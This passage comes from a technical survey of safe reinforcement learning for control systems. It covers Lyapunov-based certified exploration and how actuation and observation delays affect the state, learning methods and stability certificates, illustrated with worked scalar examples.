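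In the scalar example with a between 1.1 and 1.3, let V(x) = |x| and the policy be −1.2·x, cut off at ±1. Then L_V = 1, L_f = 1.3 and L_π = 1.2, which gives L = 3.86. With τ = 0.01, the test passes up to a distance of about 3.20 from the target, close to the ideal 3.33. With τ = 0.1, it passes only up to 2.05. Where the action is at its limit, the guaranteed decrease is 1 − 0.3·|x|, which changes by only 0.3 per unit of distance, so L is nearly 13 times larger than necessary there. Kushwaha and Biron describe this kind of conservatism, which comes from Lipschitz constants, grids and error bands, as a practical bottleneck for the whole approach. A finer grid makes the test less conservative, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

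The test also fails close to the target, because V cannot decrease by more than its current value. In the example, grid points less than 0.043 from the target fail. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this gap in their theory by assuming that the starting policy is already certified on its own small region. A new policy that acts differently in that region needs a separate argument. That argument is easy in the scalar example, because near the target each step reduces the deviation to at most a tenth of its current size.

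### Choosing the policy and the next measurement

In the idealized method, the controller searches for the policy and the level c that make the certified set V(x) ≤ c as large as possible. This search is intractable, and it ignores how well the policy performs. The practical version therefore trains the policy first, by minimizing the following sum over the grid states:

q(x, π(x)) + γ·J(μ(x, π(x))) + λ·(U(x, π(x)) − V(x) + L·τ).

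Here q is the cost of one step, γ is now the discount factor and J estimates the total future cost. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes actions that do badly in the decrease test. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the policy will pass the test, so the controller then holds the policy fixed and computes the largest level set on which every grid point passes. If the new certified region is smaller than the old one, the controller can return to the old policy.

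Exploratory actions have to meet a weaker condition than the policy's actions. They may raise V as long as the next state is certain to stay in the certified set, which means U(x, u) ≤ c. In the scalar example with a at most 1.3, a policy at x = 2 must choose an action below −0.6 to bring the state closer to the target. Exploration can safely use any action up to 0.73, because the next state is then at most 3.33. The learner can therefore push the system outwards to states where measurements are more informative. Among all safe state–action pairs, the method picks the one with the widest interval for the next value of V. The certified policy steers the system to that pair's state and takes over whenever exploration reaches the boundary.

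Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified set lies inside the true region of attraction and no exploratory action takes the system out of that region. They also prove that, after finitely many measurements, the learner explores at least as much as an idealized competitor that starts from the same safe set and is given the next value of V to within ε wherever it can safely measure. The number of measurements required grows at least in proportion to 1/ε² and to the number of grid pairs that the learner can reach safely. The exploration guarantee assumes that the controller can drive the system to any state in the certified set, which is often impossible in practice. It also applies only to the idealized version of the method, and the practical version keeps only the safety guarantee.

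### The inverted pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The motor's torque was limited, so beyond a certain angle the pendulum was sure to fall. They gave the controller a deliberately poor prior model, a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction. The best policy for this model pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region around the upright position. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the policy's estimated future cost served as the Lyapunov function.

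After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the final policy returned it to the upright position much more effectively than the starting policy.

However, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical error bounds too conservative, so they set β = 2 in the experiment instead of using the theorem's value. They acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states together. A Gaussian error stays within two standard deviations about 95% of the time, so if the errors at 100 grid points were independent, all of them would stay within the bounds only about 1% of the time. Errors at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so the real probability is higher, but the theorem no longer gives a value for it. The experiment is good evidence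 that the method works on a small problem, but weaker evidence that the full guarantee is practical.

### The seven premises

The guarantee depends on seven premises. Berkenkamp and colleagues state most of them as assumptions or conditions, but premises 5 and 6 follow from the form of their system equation, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

1. The engineer has a safe starting policy. It must bring the system to the target from every state in some region, however small. Without it, the controller has nowhere to take its first measurement safely. In the scalar example, u = −x would do, because it shrinks the deviation for every a between 1.1 and 1.3.

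2. The true system belongs to the assumed class of functions. The next state depends on the present state and action without any randomness, f has a known Lipschitz constant, and the size of the unknown part g is at most B. A brake that suddenly locks at a certain pressure breaks this premise. Noise in the motion itself, as opposed to the measurements, breaks it too. If such noise can reach a size W, the recoverable distance in the scalar example shrinks from 1/(a − 1) to (1 − W)/(a − 1), and the state converges only to a neighbourhood of the target.

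3. The error bounds are valid. With probability at least 1 − δ, they contain the true dynamics at all states and actions and after every update. For a Gaussian process, this follows from premise 2 if the engineer uses the full β. For other models it is a separate assumption.

4. The controller observes the full state. It needs x to choose an action, to evaluate V and to record usable data. A truck that measures the gap but not its own speed does not satisfy this premise.

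5. Actions take effect at once. The grid test asks whether the action chosen now lowers V at the next step. This is the wrong question if the action takes effect only several steps later.

6. The dynamics stay fixed. Suppose the controller has established that a is at most 1.25 and certified every state closer than 4. If a then rises to 1.3, a state at 3.9 moves to 4.07 and never returns. The exploration proof depends especially heavily on this premise, because it intersects each new error interval with all earlier ones and therefore never discards an outdated bound.

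7. The decrease condition holds at every state of the certified set except the target. A check of sampled states is not enough, unless Lipschitz constants or some other argument covers the states between them.

### Fitting the Lyapunov function to the true region

Even if all seven premises hold, a poor choice of V can leave much of the recoverable region uncertified. Suppose the action in the scalar example can range from −1 to 2 and the controller knows that a = 1.2. It can recover from any state between −10 and 5. The largest valid level set of x² runs from −5 to 5 and misses a third of this region. A function equal to x for positive states and −x/2 for negative ones certifies the whole region, because its level sets extend twice as far to the left of zero as to the right.

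*The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) trains a neural network to find a Lyapunov function V for a given policy. V(x) is the sum of the squared outputs of a network φ, so it can never be negative. Each layer of φ has at least as many dimensions as the one before it, and its weight matrix and activation function send only zero to zero. V is therefore zero at the target and positive elsewhere before training, which leaves only the decrease condition to learn.

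They treat the rest as a classification problem, in which V should be below 1 at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. Since nobody knows in advance which states are safe, the certified set grows in rounds:

1. The program finds the largest level set of V that passes the grid test.
2. It samples states from a somewhat larger level set and simulates each for a fixed number of steps. States that end up in the certified set count as safe, since the system is sure to converge from there.
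3. It adjusts the network to fit these labels and penalizes it wherever V rises at a state labelled safe.
4. It repeats the grid test with the new V.

Wrong labels or poor training can shrink the certified set, but they cannot make an unsafe state count as safe, because the grid test is a separate step. Richards and colleagues do not guarantee that the set grows in each round or ever fills the true region. In their experience, the decrease condition tended to fail near the target, where V is almost flat, so they gave violations there more weight.

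Richards and colleagues compared the network with two standard Lyapunov functions on a simulated pendulum with a torque limit. After 18 rounds, the network's certified set covered most of the true region, more than a quadratic function could. A sixth-degree polynomial from sum-of-squares programming certified only a small set, but that technique was at a disadvantage because it cannot represent the torque limit. The experiment used the pendulum's true dynamics both to simulate states and to check the certificate. When the dynamics are unknown, Richards and colleagues suggest using a Gaussian process's mean prediction for the simulations. The final check would still need the error bounds.

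### What later methods keep and what they give up

Some successors keep the calibrated model. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, used *model predictive control*, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. They computed error bounds for the whole predicted trajectory and required every plan to end in a set known to be safe, so the controller always has a safe way to continue. This guarantees with high probability that the system satisfies its constraints throughout learning, but not that it converges to a target. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also keeps the Gaussian process and its error bounds, and reports that obtaining safe policies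 in practice takes significantly fewer samples than its theory requires.

Other researchers keep premise 7, the decrease at every state, but replace both the hand-made Lyapunov function and the grid. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularizing this approach. They trained a controller and a neural network that served as the Lyapunov function together, while a second program searched for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to unknown dynamics by learning a neural model of the system and using Lipschitz bounds to transfer the certificate from the model to the real system.

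*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a training term that enlarges the certified region. It also proves the Lyapunov conditions for all states in the verified domain, including those near the target, where many numerical checks fail. Earlier methods could usually only refine a controller and Lyapunov function that already worked. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) produces an almost working pair in its first stage, then refines them in its second until a neural network verifier can confirm the result. The computer's search therefore doesn't need a starting policy, although a machine that has to collect its own data still does.

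*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) writes the dynamics as a combination of chosen functions and computes the coefficients from recorded data. In a simulation of an iron ball levitated by a magnet, a system with three state variables, the solver dReal proved that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout the domain. The true decrease region was larger than any level set the method could certify. This is strong evidence for premise 7, but the proof covers only the equations given to the solver. If the chosen functions cannot represent the real magnet, premise 2 fails and the proof applies to a different system.

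Methods for larger networks often use the Lyapunov conditions only in training. *Safe Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov Functions* (Zhang, 2024), a course project, modifies SAVED, a planning method that learns from imperfect demonstrations. SAVED estimates the cost beyond the end of each plan with a neural network, which Zhang replaced with a Lyapunov network. The new function is positive by construction, but training only penalizes it for rising on the recorded transitions. Five neural networks together model the dynamics, without a proven error bound. On four simulated tasks in which a point had to reach a goal, three of them with obstacles, the new version had lower costs than SAVED and varied less between runs. SAVED got stuck in local minima of its estimated cost even without obstacles, and the Lyapunov network reduced this problem.

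The results suggest that a Lyapunov function can guide a planner well, but the stability claim has much weaker support. Zhang relies on a result by Mittal and colleagues that holds only if the weight on the Lyapunov function exceeds some minimum. Training became numerically unstable with a weight of 1, so Zhang reduced it to values such as 0.001 but did not show that these exceed the minimum. The project does not certify any region and leaves a proof of asymptotic stability to future work.

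*NLBAC* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy with both Lyapunov and barrier constraints. It models the system with a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that learns the state's rate of change and can therefore predict over time steps of any length. The Lyapunov function is the expected discounted distance from the goal, and it must fall by a fixed fraction at every step. If the engineer supplies a barrier function, a backup policy trained only on the barrier constraint takes over when the system gets stuck near an obstacle.

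If no such barrier function is available, the method learns one. Each step that violates safety earns a fixed negative score and every other step earns zero, so the expected discounted total is zero exactly at the states from which the policy never causes a violation. Zhao and colleagues prove that each policy update preserves or enlarges this set of states and that the set eventually includes every state from which safety is possible. The proof assumes that the optimizer finds a policy satisfying the barrier constraint at every state where one exists. They acknowledge that the gradient-based optimization they use in practice usually finds only a local solution, whose safe set may be smaller. The stability condition also concerns only the average distance from the goal, and the neural model has no error bound to support premise 3. With a learned barrier, the method also can't guarantee safety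 during learning, because the barrier contains no information about danger until the data include some violations.

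## Why delay changes what counts as the state

The grid test of Berkenkamp and colleagues relies on actions taking effect at once. With an actuation delay, the next state depends on actions that have been issued but have not yet taken effect, and x(t) does not contain them.

### How delay turns a good policy into an unstable one

In the scalar example without delay, the policy u = −1.2·x brings any deviation to zero in one step. Now let d = 1, with no noise, a start at x = 10 and no action pending. The same policy produces the states

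10, 12, 2.4, −11.5, −16.7, −6.2, 12.6, 22.6, 12.0, −12.7, …

Each correction would have been right one step earlier. By the time it takes effect, the state has changed, so the policy overshoots by more and more.

The state comes close to 12 three times in this sequence, and the policy chooses nearly the same action each time. Yet the next state is 2.4 after the first visit, 22.6 after the second and −12.7 after the third. These next states differ because the actions issued one step before each visit were different: −12, about 7.5 and about −27, respectively. The present state and action are no longer enough to predict the next state, so the process is not Markov for a policy that reads only x(t).

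A smaller gain can still work. With u = −k·x, the closed loop is x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − k·x(t−d). Its solutions are built from terms of the form zᵗ, where z is a root of

zᵈ⁺¹ − 1.2·zᵈ + k = 0.

The loop is stable exactly when every root has size below 1. For d = 1, the product of the two roots is k, so k must be below 1. At k = 1.2, both roots have size √1.2 ≈ 1.095, so the oscillation grows by about 9.5% per step. The gain k must also exceed 0.2 at every delay, because a weaker correction cannot offset the 20% growth per step.

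| Delay d | Gains k that stabilize the system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.566 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.374 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.267 |
| 5 or more | none |

The last row follows from the Gauss–Lucas theorem, which states that the roots of a polynomial's derivative lie in the smallest convex region containing the polynomial's own roots. The derivative has a root at 1.2·d/(d+1), which is 1 when d = 5 and larger for longer delays. If all the polynomial's roots had magnitude below 1, this root would too, so no k stabilizes the system when d is 5 or more. For a general a above 1, a stabilizing gain exists exactly when a is below 1 + 1/d. A system that grows by only 5% per step can therefore be stabilized with a delay of up to 19 steps.

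*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* calls policies that use only the last observed state *memoryless* and notes that they can be efficient in practice. The table suggests that this is likely only when the delay is short compared with the time the system takes to diverge.

### Putting the pending actions into the state

The remedy is to count the pending actions as part of the state. The *augmented state* is

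z(t) = (x(t), u(t−1), u(t−2), …, u(t−d)),

the current state together with the actions issued but not yet in effect. From one step to the next it changes to

z(t+1) = (1.2·x(t) + u(t−d) + w(t), u(t), u(t−1), …, u(t−d+1)).

The oldest action in the queue acts on the system and leaves. The others move up one place, and the new action joins at the back. The right-hand side contains only parts of z(t), the new action u(t), and noise. If the noise at each step is independent of the past, earlier history adds nothing to the forecast, so the Markov property holds again.

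In *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that a policy that takes the augmented state as input produces the same process of states and rewards whether it acts on the delayed system or on the augmented system without delay. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore work on the augmented problem.

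A controller with access to the queue can predict the state its input will act on and cancel it, which is the basic idea of predictor control. For d = 1, the policy u(t) = −1.2·(1.2·x(t) + u(t−1)) does this. From x = 10 with an empty queue, the states are 10, 12 and 0. The same approach stabilizes the noise-free example at any delay, including d = 5, where no memoryless gain can.

V(x) = x² still rises from 100 to 144 on the first step of this successful run. A one-step test on x alone would therefore reject the policy, whereas a Lyapunov function of the whole augmented state can account for the pending action. Safety also depends on both x and the queue. Suppose d = 1 and x must not exceed 11. The state x = 10 is safe for the next step if the pending action is −2, since the next state is again 10. If the pending action is 0, the next state is 12 and no new command can prevent the violation.

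Augmentation restores the Markov property but not the lost time. Noise of size up to W enters at every step, and the action chosen at time t first affects the state at t+d+1. Until then the controller cannot respond to new noise. The smallest range in which any policy can hold the state against the worst noise therefore has radius

W·(1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2ᵈ),

which is W without delay, 2.2·W for d = 1 and about 9.9·W for d = 5. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* proves the corresponding result for rewards: the longer the delay, the lower the best return that any policy can attain.

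### When late observations and late actions pose the same problem

Under an action delay of d steps, the controller knows x(t) and the d actions that will take effect before its new one. Under an observation delay of d steps, it knows x(t−d) and the d actions that have taken effect since. In both cases, it knows a state and the d actions that follow it, and must choose the action after those. Chen and colleagues cite a 2003 proof of this equivalence by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same result more narrowly, treating action delay as a subset of the observation-delay problem.

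In the scalar example, the policy u(t) = −k·x(t−d) produces the same closed loop as an actuation delay of d, so the table of gains applies to observation delay, actuation delay, and any mixture of the two with the same total delay.

The equivalence needs a constant, known delay and a controller that remembers its own actions, in addition to the equal starting information that Sintes and colleagues require. Rewards can also break the equivalence, because an immediate reward for staying close to the target would reveal something about a state the controller has not yet observed. Lee, Kim and Han (2026) rule this out in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* by assuming that each reward arrives together with its state.

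The equivalence also applies only to choosing actions. If the system leaves the permitted set, an operator sees this immediately under an actuation delay but only d steps later under an observation delay.

### Learning only what the delay leaves unknown

The queue in the augmented state always moves up one place, so a model-based learner wastes effort if it learns that shift from data. Delay-Aware Trajectory Sampling, a method from Chen and colleagues, programs the shift directly and learns only how the system responds to the action that takes effect.

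The separation depends on pairing each action with the right transition. In the unstable run above, a learner that ignores the delay would record that action −12 took the state from 10 to 12. Solving a·10 − 12 = 12 gives a = 2.4. The next two records give 1.4 and −3.6, so a constant system appears to drift wildly. If the learner pairs each transition with the action issued one step earlier, all three records give a = 1.2.

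Correct pairing also keeps the model small, because the model needs only x(t) and u(t−d) as inputs, however long the queue is. The Gaussian-process error bounds from the delay-free case therefore still apply to the one-step model, provided the engineer knows d.

At each step, Delay-Aware Trajectory Sampling chooses an action as follows:

1. It observes the current state and runs the learned model through the queued actions to estimate the state on which the new action will act. It uses many simulated copies, called particles, to represent the uncertainty.
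2. From there it simulates many candidate action sequences and scores each by its predicted reward.
3. It keeps the best candidates, samples new ones near them and repeats the comparison.
4. It adds the first action of the best sequence to the queue.

The model is an ensemble of neural networks that predict probability distributions. Chen and colleagues based the method on PETS, a planner for systems without delay, and compared several versions on four simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. With a one-step delay, the new method performed as well as PETS did without any delay. PETS applied to the delayed system without accounting for the delay did worst, although it made some progress on the two easier tasks, a pendulum and a cart with a pole. A version that learned the whole augmented transition did about as well as the new method on the easier tasks but much worse on the harder ones,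 a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot.

The learned model also transfers to other delays because it does not contain the delay. On the pendulum, a model trained with a delay of 1 scored 154 at that delay and 153 at a delay of 16. RTAC, a model-free method that must be retrained for each delay, fell from 121 to −123. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, since RTAC avoids the extra learning only for one-step delays. On the walker, the standard deviations were often as large as the average scores or larger, so those results only weakly support transfer. The ensemble also has no proven error bound, so the premise of a calibrated model is unsupported.

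Zhan and colleagues extend transfer to recorded data by training a policy entirely on logs from a system without delay and then running it under delay. A transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, infers the present state from the last observation and the actions taken since. They train the transformer together with the policy, because errors in a separately trained predictor accumulate once the policy leads the system away from the recorded states.

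### Merging augmented states

For methods that learn a policy directly on the augmented state, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the delay. A hydraulic car brake usually takes more than 0.4 seconds to produce the desired deceleration, according to Chen and colleagues. That means a queue of at least four actions at ten steps per second, and at least forty at a hundred. With five possible brake settings and a delay of ten steps, each physical state has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, augmented versions.

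Many augmented states call for the same action. In the noise-free scalar example with an observation delay of one step, the present state is 10 whether the controller last saw x = 10 and then applied −2, or last saw x = 5 and then applied 4. The controller can therefore treat the two cases alike. Lee and colleagues merge all augmented states that imply the same probabilities for the present state. Without randomness in the dynamics, the merged problem has no more states than the original problem without delay. They prove that its best policy is also the best policy for the delayed system. A standard bound on the number of samples needed to learn this policy is of the same order as without delay.

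With random dynamics, two augmented states rarely imply exactly the same probabilities, so Lee and colleagues merge states whose probabilities differ by at most a chosen amount. They bound the resulting loss in expected return, but a bound on return does not show that the policy keeps the system in a permitted set.

Their practical algorithm takes a shortcut that is exact only for deterministic dynamics. It realigns the records in time, uses them to learn a policy for the system without delay, and trains the delayed policy to match that one. They tested it on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with five seeds and fixed delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. At a delay of 20, it outscored every competing method on every task. Its scores, averaged over training, were 35% to 82% of those a standard algorithm achieved without delay, compared with 26% to 63% for BPQL, the method it builds on. At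 delays of 5 and 10, a competing method that imitates a delay-free policy did better on two of the six tasks.

Lee and colleagues also added noise to the actions on five of the tasks, at a delay of 10. When the noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the largest action, the method kept at least 90% of its noise-free score. At 10%, it kept 65% to 84%, and on three tasks it lost a larger share of its score than BPQL did. Such losses are expected, because the method's central simplification is exact only without noise.

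### What random delays add

When the observation delay varies, the age of the latest known state varies too. If the controller observes full states with time stamps, it can still use the newest one and the actions issued since then. By the Markov property, an older state that arrives late adds no information.

This no longer holds when a single observation reveals only part of the state. A truck that measures its gap but not its speed needs several readings to estimate how fast the gap is closing, so a late reading can still improve the estimate. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Suppose a controller needs to know whether a sensor has reported an even or odd number of ones so far. If one report is missing, the others reveal nothing about the answer. When the missing report arrives, a controller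 that stored the earlier reports can work out the answer, but one that kept only its latest estimate cannot. For the process to be Markov again, the state has to include every observation still in transit, along with its delay.

Karamzade and colleagues therefore store recent observations with their time stamps. When a late observation arrives, the controller goes back to just before the earliest gap in the record and recomputes its estimate from there. At each step it uses the observation if available and otherwise the model's prediction. They built this into Dreamer, a method that learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model. The program waits for all observations to arrive before storing an episode, so the model learns from complete, correctly ordered records.

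The method's results on six MuJoCo tasks were good but uneven. With random delays of up to 10 steps, it scored 1,854 on a simulated humanoid, against 1,063 for the best rival. With delays of up to 20 steps, it scored 2,959 on the running task HalfCheetah, against 4,243 for a rival. A robot arm also had to complete four tasks from camera images within 50 steps. With delays of about 20 steps, the new method reached a target position in every trial, while a memoryless policy succeeded in a quarter of them, down from all of them when delays were at most 5 steps. The new method's prediction errors accumulate across gaps, and its computation grows in proportion to the longest delay.

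*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* takes a much simpler approach. The controller waits to use each observed state until that state is as old as the longest possible delay. This makes the random delay constant, so any method for constant delays applies. Combined with BPQL, the approach achieved the following average scores on six MuJoCo tasks, scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is a standard algorithm without delay.

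| Longest delay | Conservative agent | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 10 steps | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 20 steps | 0.48 | 0.37 |

Holding information back makes the controller act on older states than necessary. If delays range evenly from 1 to 20 steps, the average is 10.5, but this controller always acts on states 20 steps old. Karamzade and colleagues argue that a good method for random delays should do better when the delays are short, since otherwise one could pad every delay to the maximum. Their own method, trained on delays of up to 20 steps, did better when tested on delays of up to 10.

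However, padding every delay to the same length makes stability easier to certify, a benefit that return does not measure. A proof for a constant delay applies directly to the padded system, whereas a system that is stable at every constant delay in a range may still be unstable when the delay varies within that range. This benefit depends on the delay having a firm upper limit. If messages are occasionally very late, *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* suggests using a cut-off shorter than the longest delay and reusing the previous state whenever a message misses it. The delay is then no longer constant, so the constant-delay proof stops applying when messages miss the cut-off.

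### High return without a safety proof

All these experiments measure return or the share of successful trials, and none of the methods has a proof of safety. Their theorems show instead that the augmented problem is equivalent to the delayed one, that merging states preserves the best policy, or that padding produces a constant delay. Return reflects some failures, since tasks such as the humanoid can end early when the robot gets into an unsafe position. But return is an average, like an expected cost, so it can hide rare failures.

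Alves Neto, in his survey of February 2026, finds the same gap across the field. He sorts the methods into five families:

- state augmentation, which adds past actions and observations to the policy's input;
- recurrent policies, neural networks that learn what to remember from the past;
- predictor-based methods, which use a model to estimate the current or future state;
- domain randomization, which varies the delay during training so that the policy learns to cope with many delays;
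- safe reinforcement learning, which imposes explicit constraints or corrects unsafe actions.

Alves Neto's comparison lists the safety guarantees of the first four as "None" and those of safe reinforcement learning as "Strong". The "Strong" rating needs qualification because most of those guarantees assume up-to-date information. He writes that the integration of these methods with delay remains incomplete, and names stability certificates under variable and random delays as a critical open problem.

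The scalar example shows how an unsafe action can pass a safety check that uses outdated information. Suppose x must not exceed 11, and the controller receives each state one step late. It receives 9 and treats this as the present state. Since 1.2·9 + 0.2 = 11, the action 0.2 passes the check. But if the previous action was also 0.2, the true state is already 11, and the new action takes it to 13.4.

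## Stability certificates for systems with delay

A certificate for a delayed system must account for actions that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. It can be an ordinary Lyapunov function of the augmented state, a Krasovskii functional of the recent history, or a Razumikhin function of the present state alone.

### A Lyapunov function that counts the pending action

The augmented state z(t) turns the delayed system into an ordinary one, so a Lyapunov function of z has to meet the same conditions as in the delay-free case, and the same convergence proof applies.

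In the scalar example with d = 1, no noise and the policy u = −0.5·x, the closed loop is

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − 0.5·x(t−1).

The pending action is −0.5·x(t−1), so the pair x(t), x(t−1) contains the same information as the augmented state. A natural candidate is a quadratic function of both,

V = p·x(t)² + 2q·x(t)·x(t−1) + r·x(t−1)²,

that falls by exactly x(t)² + x(t−1)² at each step. Substituting the closed loop and comparing coefficients gives three equations:

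- −1.2·p − q = 2·q, from the product x(t)·x(t−1)
- 0.25·p = r − 1, from x(t−1)²
- 1.44·p + 2.4·q + r = p − 1, from x(t)²

Their solution is

V = 7.41·x(t)² − 5.93·x(t)·x(t−1) + 2.85·x(t−1)².

For a given x(t), the smallest possible value of V is 4.33·x(t)², so V is positive for every nonzero pair. Starting from x(0) = 1 and x(−1) = 0, the state first moves away from the target, but V falls at every step.

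| Step | x | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.41 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 6.41 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

With the unstable gain k = 1.2, the same calculation gives p = −6.47, so V is negative for some states and proves nothing.

Level sets of V are again safe sets, but they now contain pairs of states. Suppose |x| must not exceed 11 and no action is pending at the start. Since V never increases and is at least 4.33·x², it certifies starting states with |x| up to 8.4. The true limit is about 9.2, because |x| peaks at 1.2 times its starting value.

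### Krasovskii functionals

In continuous time, the state passes through infinitely many values during the delay, and all of them can affect the future. The state of such a system is therefore a function over the delay period (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022, *Control Barrier Functionals*). A *functional* is a function whose argument is itself a function. A Krasovskii functional assigns a number to the system's recent history. This number is zero only if the whole history is zero, and it falls along every trajectory.

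In discrete time with a fixed delay, the history is just the list x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−d), so the functional is an ordinary function of d + 1 states. The quadratic V above is therefore a Krasovskii functional. Replacing x(t−1) by −2·u(t−1) gives

V = 7.41·x(t)² + 11.85·x(t)·u(t−1) + 11.41·u(t−1)²,

which is the same certificate written on the augmented state. If the policy also reads the queue of pending actions, past states alone no longer determine what happens next, and the history must include past actions as well.

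*On Lyapunov theory for delay difference inclusions* proves for discrete time that a Krasovskii function exists if and only if the system is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that the target is stable and every trajectory converges to it. An engineer who searches only simple forms can still miss such a function. For example, p·x(t)² + r·x(t−1)² with positive p and r cannot certify the loop above. If x(t−1) = 0, the function's next value is (1.44·p + r)·x(t)², which is more than its current value, p·x(t)². The product term in V accounts for the correction already under way.

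Kiss and colleagues extend barrier functions in the same way, so that the safe set contains histories instead of single states. The safety rule can also involve past states. Their theory covers delays in the state but does not address stability or disturbances.

### Razumikhin functions

A Krasovskii functional needs more arguments as the delay grows. For a truck with three state variables and a brake delay of 40 steps, a function on the augmented state has 43 arguments. A Razumikhin function V(x) has only three, but it may rise at some steps.

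Schlaginhaufen, Wenk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems*, state the condition for continuous time. For a delay r and constants α > 0 and q > 1, it requires

dV/dt ≤ −α·V(x(t)) whenever V(x(t+s)) ≤ q·V(x(t)) for every s from −r to 0.

V therefore has to decrease only when its current value is large compared with its recent values. This is enough because V changes continuously, so it would have to reach its recent maximum before exceeding it, and the condition forces V to decrease at that point.

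In discrete time V can jump over the old maximum in one step, so the condition has to limit the next value directly. One way is to require, for some ρ below 1,

V(x(t+1)) ≤ ρ·max{V(x(t)), V(x(t−1)), …, V(x(t−d))}.

Let M be the largest of the d + 1 most recent values of V. The next value is at most ρ·M, and so is each one after it. After d + 1 steps, all the old values have left the window, so the maximum has fallen to at most ρ·M. It falls by at least the same factor every d + 1 steps, so V tends to zero.

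The condition also gives a safe set of ordinary states. If the last d + 1 states all satisfy V ≤ c, every later state does too. *Guide on set invariance for delay difference equations* notes that such sets provide a region of attraction, which is otherwise hard to obtain without the augmented state.

However, the condition can fail for stable systems, including the scalar loop that the quadratic V just certified. Take any continuous V with bounded level sets, and let m be the largest state with V(m) ≤ c. If x(t) = m and x(t−1) = 0, both states have V ≤ c, but the next state is 1.2·m, where V > c. Therefore, no Razumikhin function can satisfy the condition. The same argument applies to every gain and every delay d ≥ 1 in the scalar example, because the state is multiplied by 1.2 whenever the action taking effect is zero.

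*Set-Induced Stability Results for Delay Difference Equations* shows that a Razumikhin function exists exactly when the system has a D-contractive set. Roughly, a set is D-contractive if, whenever all recent states lie in it, the next state lies in a smaller copy of it. Some stable systems have no such set and therefore no Razumikhin function.

Looking further back can help. In the scalar loop, x can only move from 0 to 1 if it was −2 one step before the 0. The rise to 1.2 is then no new maximum. More generally, every history of three states that the loop can produce satisfies

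|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.992·max{|x(t)|, |x(t−1)|, |x(t−2)|},

so V(x) = |x| passes once the window contains three states instead of two. The longer test says nothing about the first step, before the loop has produced such a history. From x(0) = 1 and x(−1) = −1, for instance, the state rises to 1.7. *Necessary and sufficient Razumikhin-type conditions for stability of delay difference equations* proves that a suitably relaxed condition accepts every stable system of this type, whereas earlier Razumikhin tests could reject some.

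Whenever the Razumikhin condition holds, it also yields a Krasovskii functional. *On input-to-state stability of delay difference equations* gives an explicit construction. A simple version for the discrete condition above sets λ = ρ^(1/(d+1)) and takes

W = max{V(x(t)), λ·V(x(t−1)), …, λᵈ·V(x(t−d))}.

Each old value is multiplied by another factor of λ as it moves back one place, and the new value is at most ρ·λ⁻ᵈ·W = λ·W. W therefore falls to at most λ times its previous value at every step, even when V rises.

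| Certificate | Argument | When it must fall | Exists for every globally asymptotically stable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function on the augmented state | present state and pending actions | every step | yes |
| Krasovskii functional | recent history | every step | yes |
| Razumikhin function | present state | when its value is large compared with recent ones | no |

### Which delays a guarantee covers

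The quadratic V certifies the gain k = 0.5 for a delay of exactly one step. If the real delay is three steps, only gains between 0.2 and 0.374 stabilize the loop, so it diverges with k = 0.5 even though the certificate was correct for a one-step delay.

A guarantee for *all delays up to a bound* may cover only delays that are unknown but constant, or it may also cover delays that vary from step to step, which is harder. In the scalar example, k = 0.35 stabilizes the system at every constant delay from 0 to 3. With k = 0.95, the loop is stable if the delay is always 0 and also if it is always 1. But if the delay repeats the pattern 0, 1, 1, the state goes from 1 to 0.25, −0.65 and −1.0175, and its magnitude grows by 1.75% every three steps.

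To cover a varying delay, a single function must fall whichever delay occurs. For k = 0.5, the quadratic V does this. At a step without delay the next state is 0.7·x(t), and V falls by

5.07·x(t)² − 5.93·x(t)·x(t−1) + 2.85·x(t−1)²,

which is positive for every nonzero pair. V therefore proves stability for any sequence of delays of 0 and 1.

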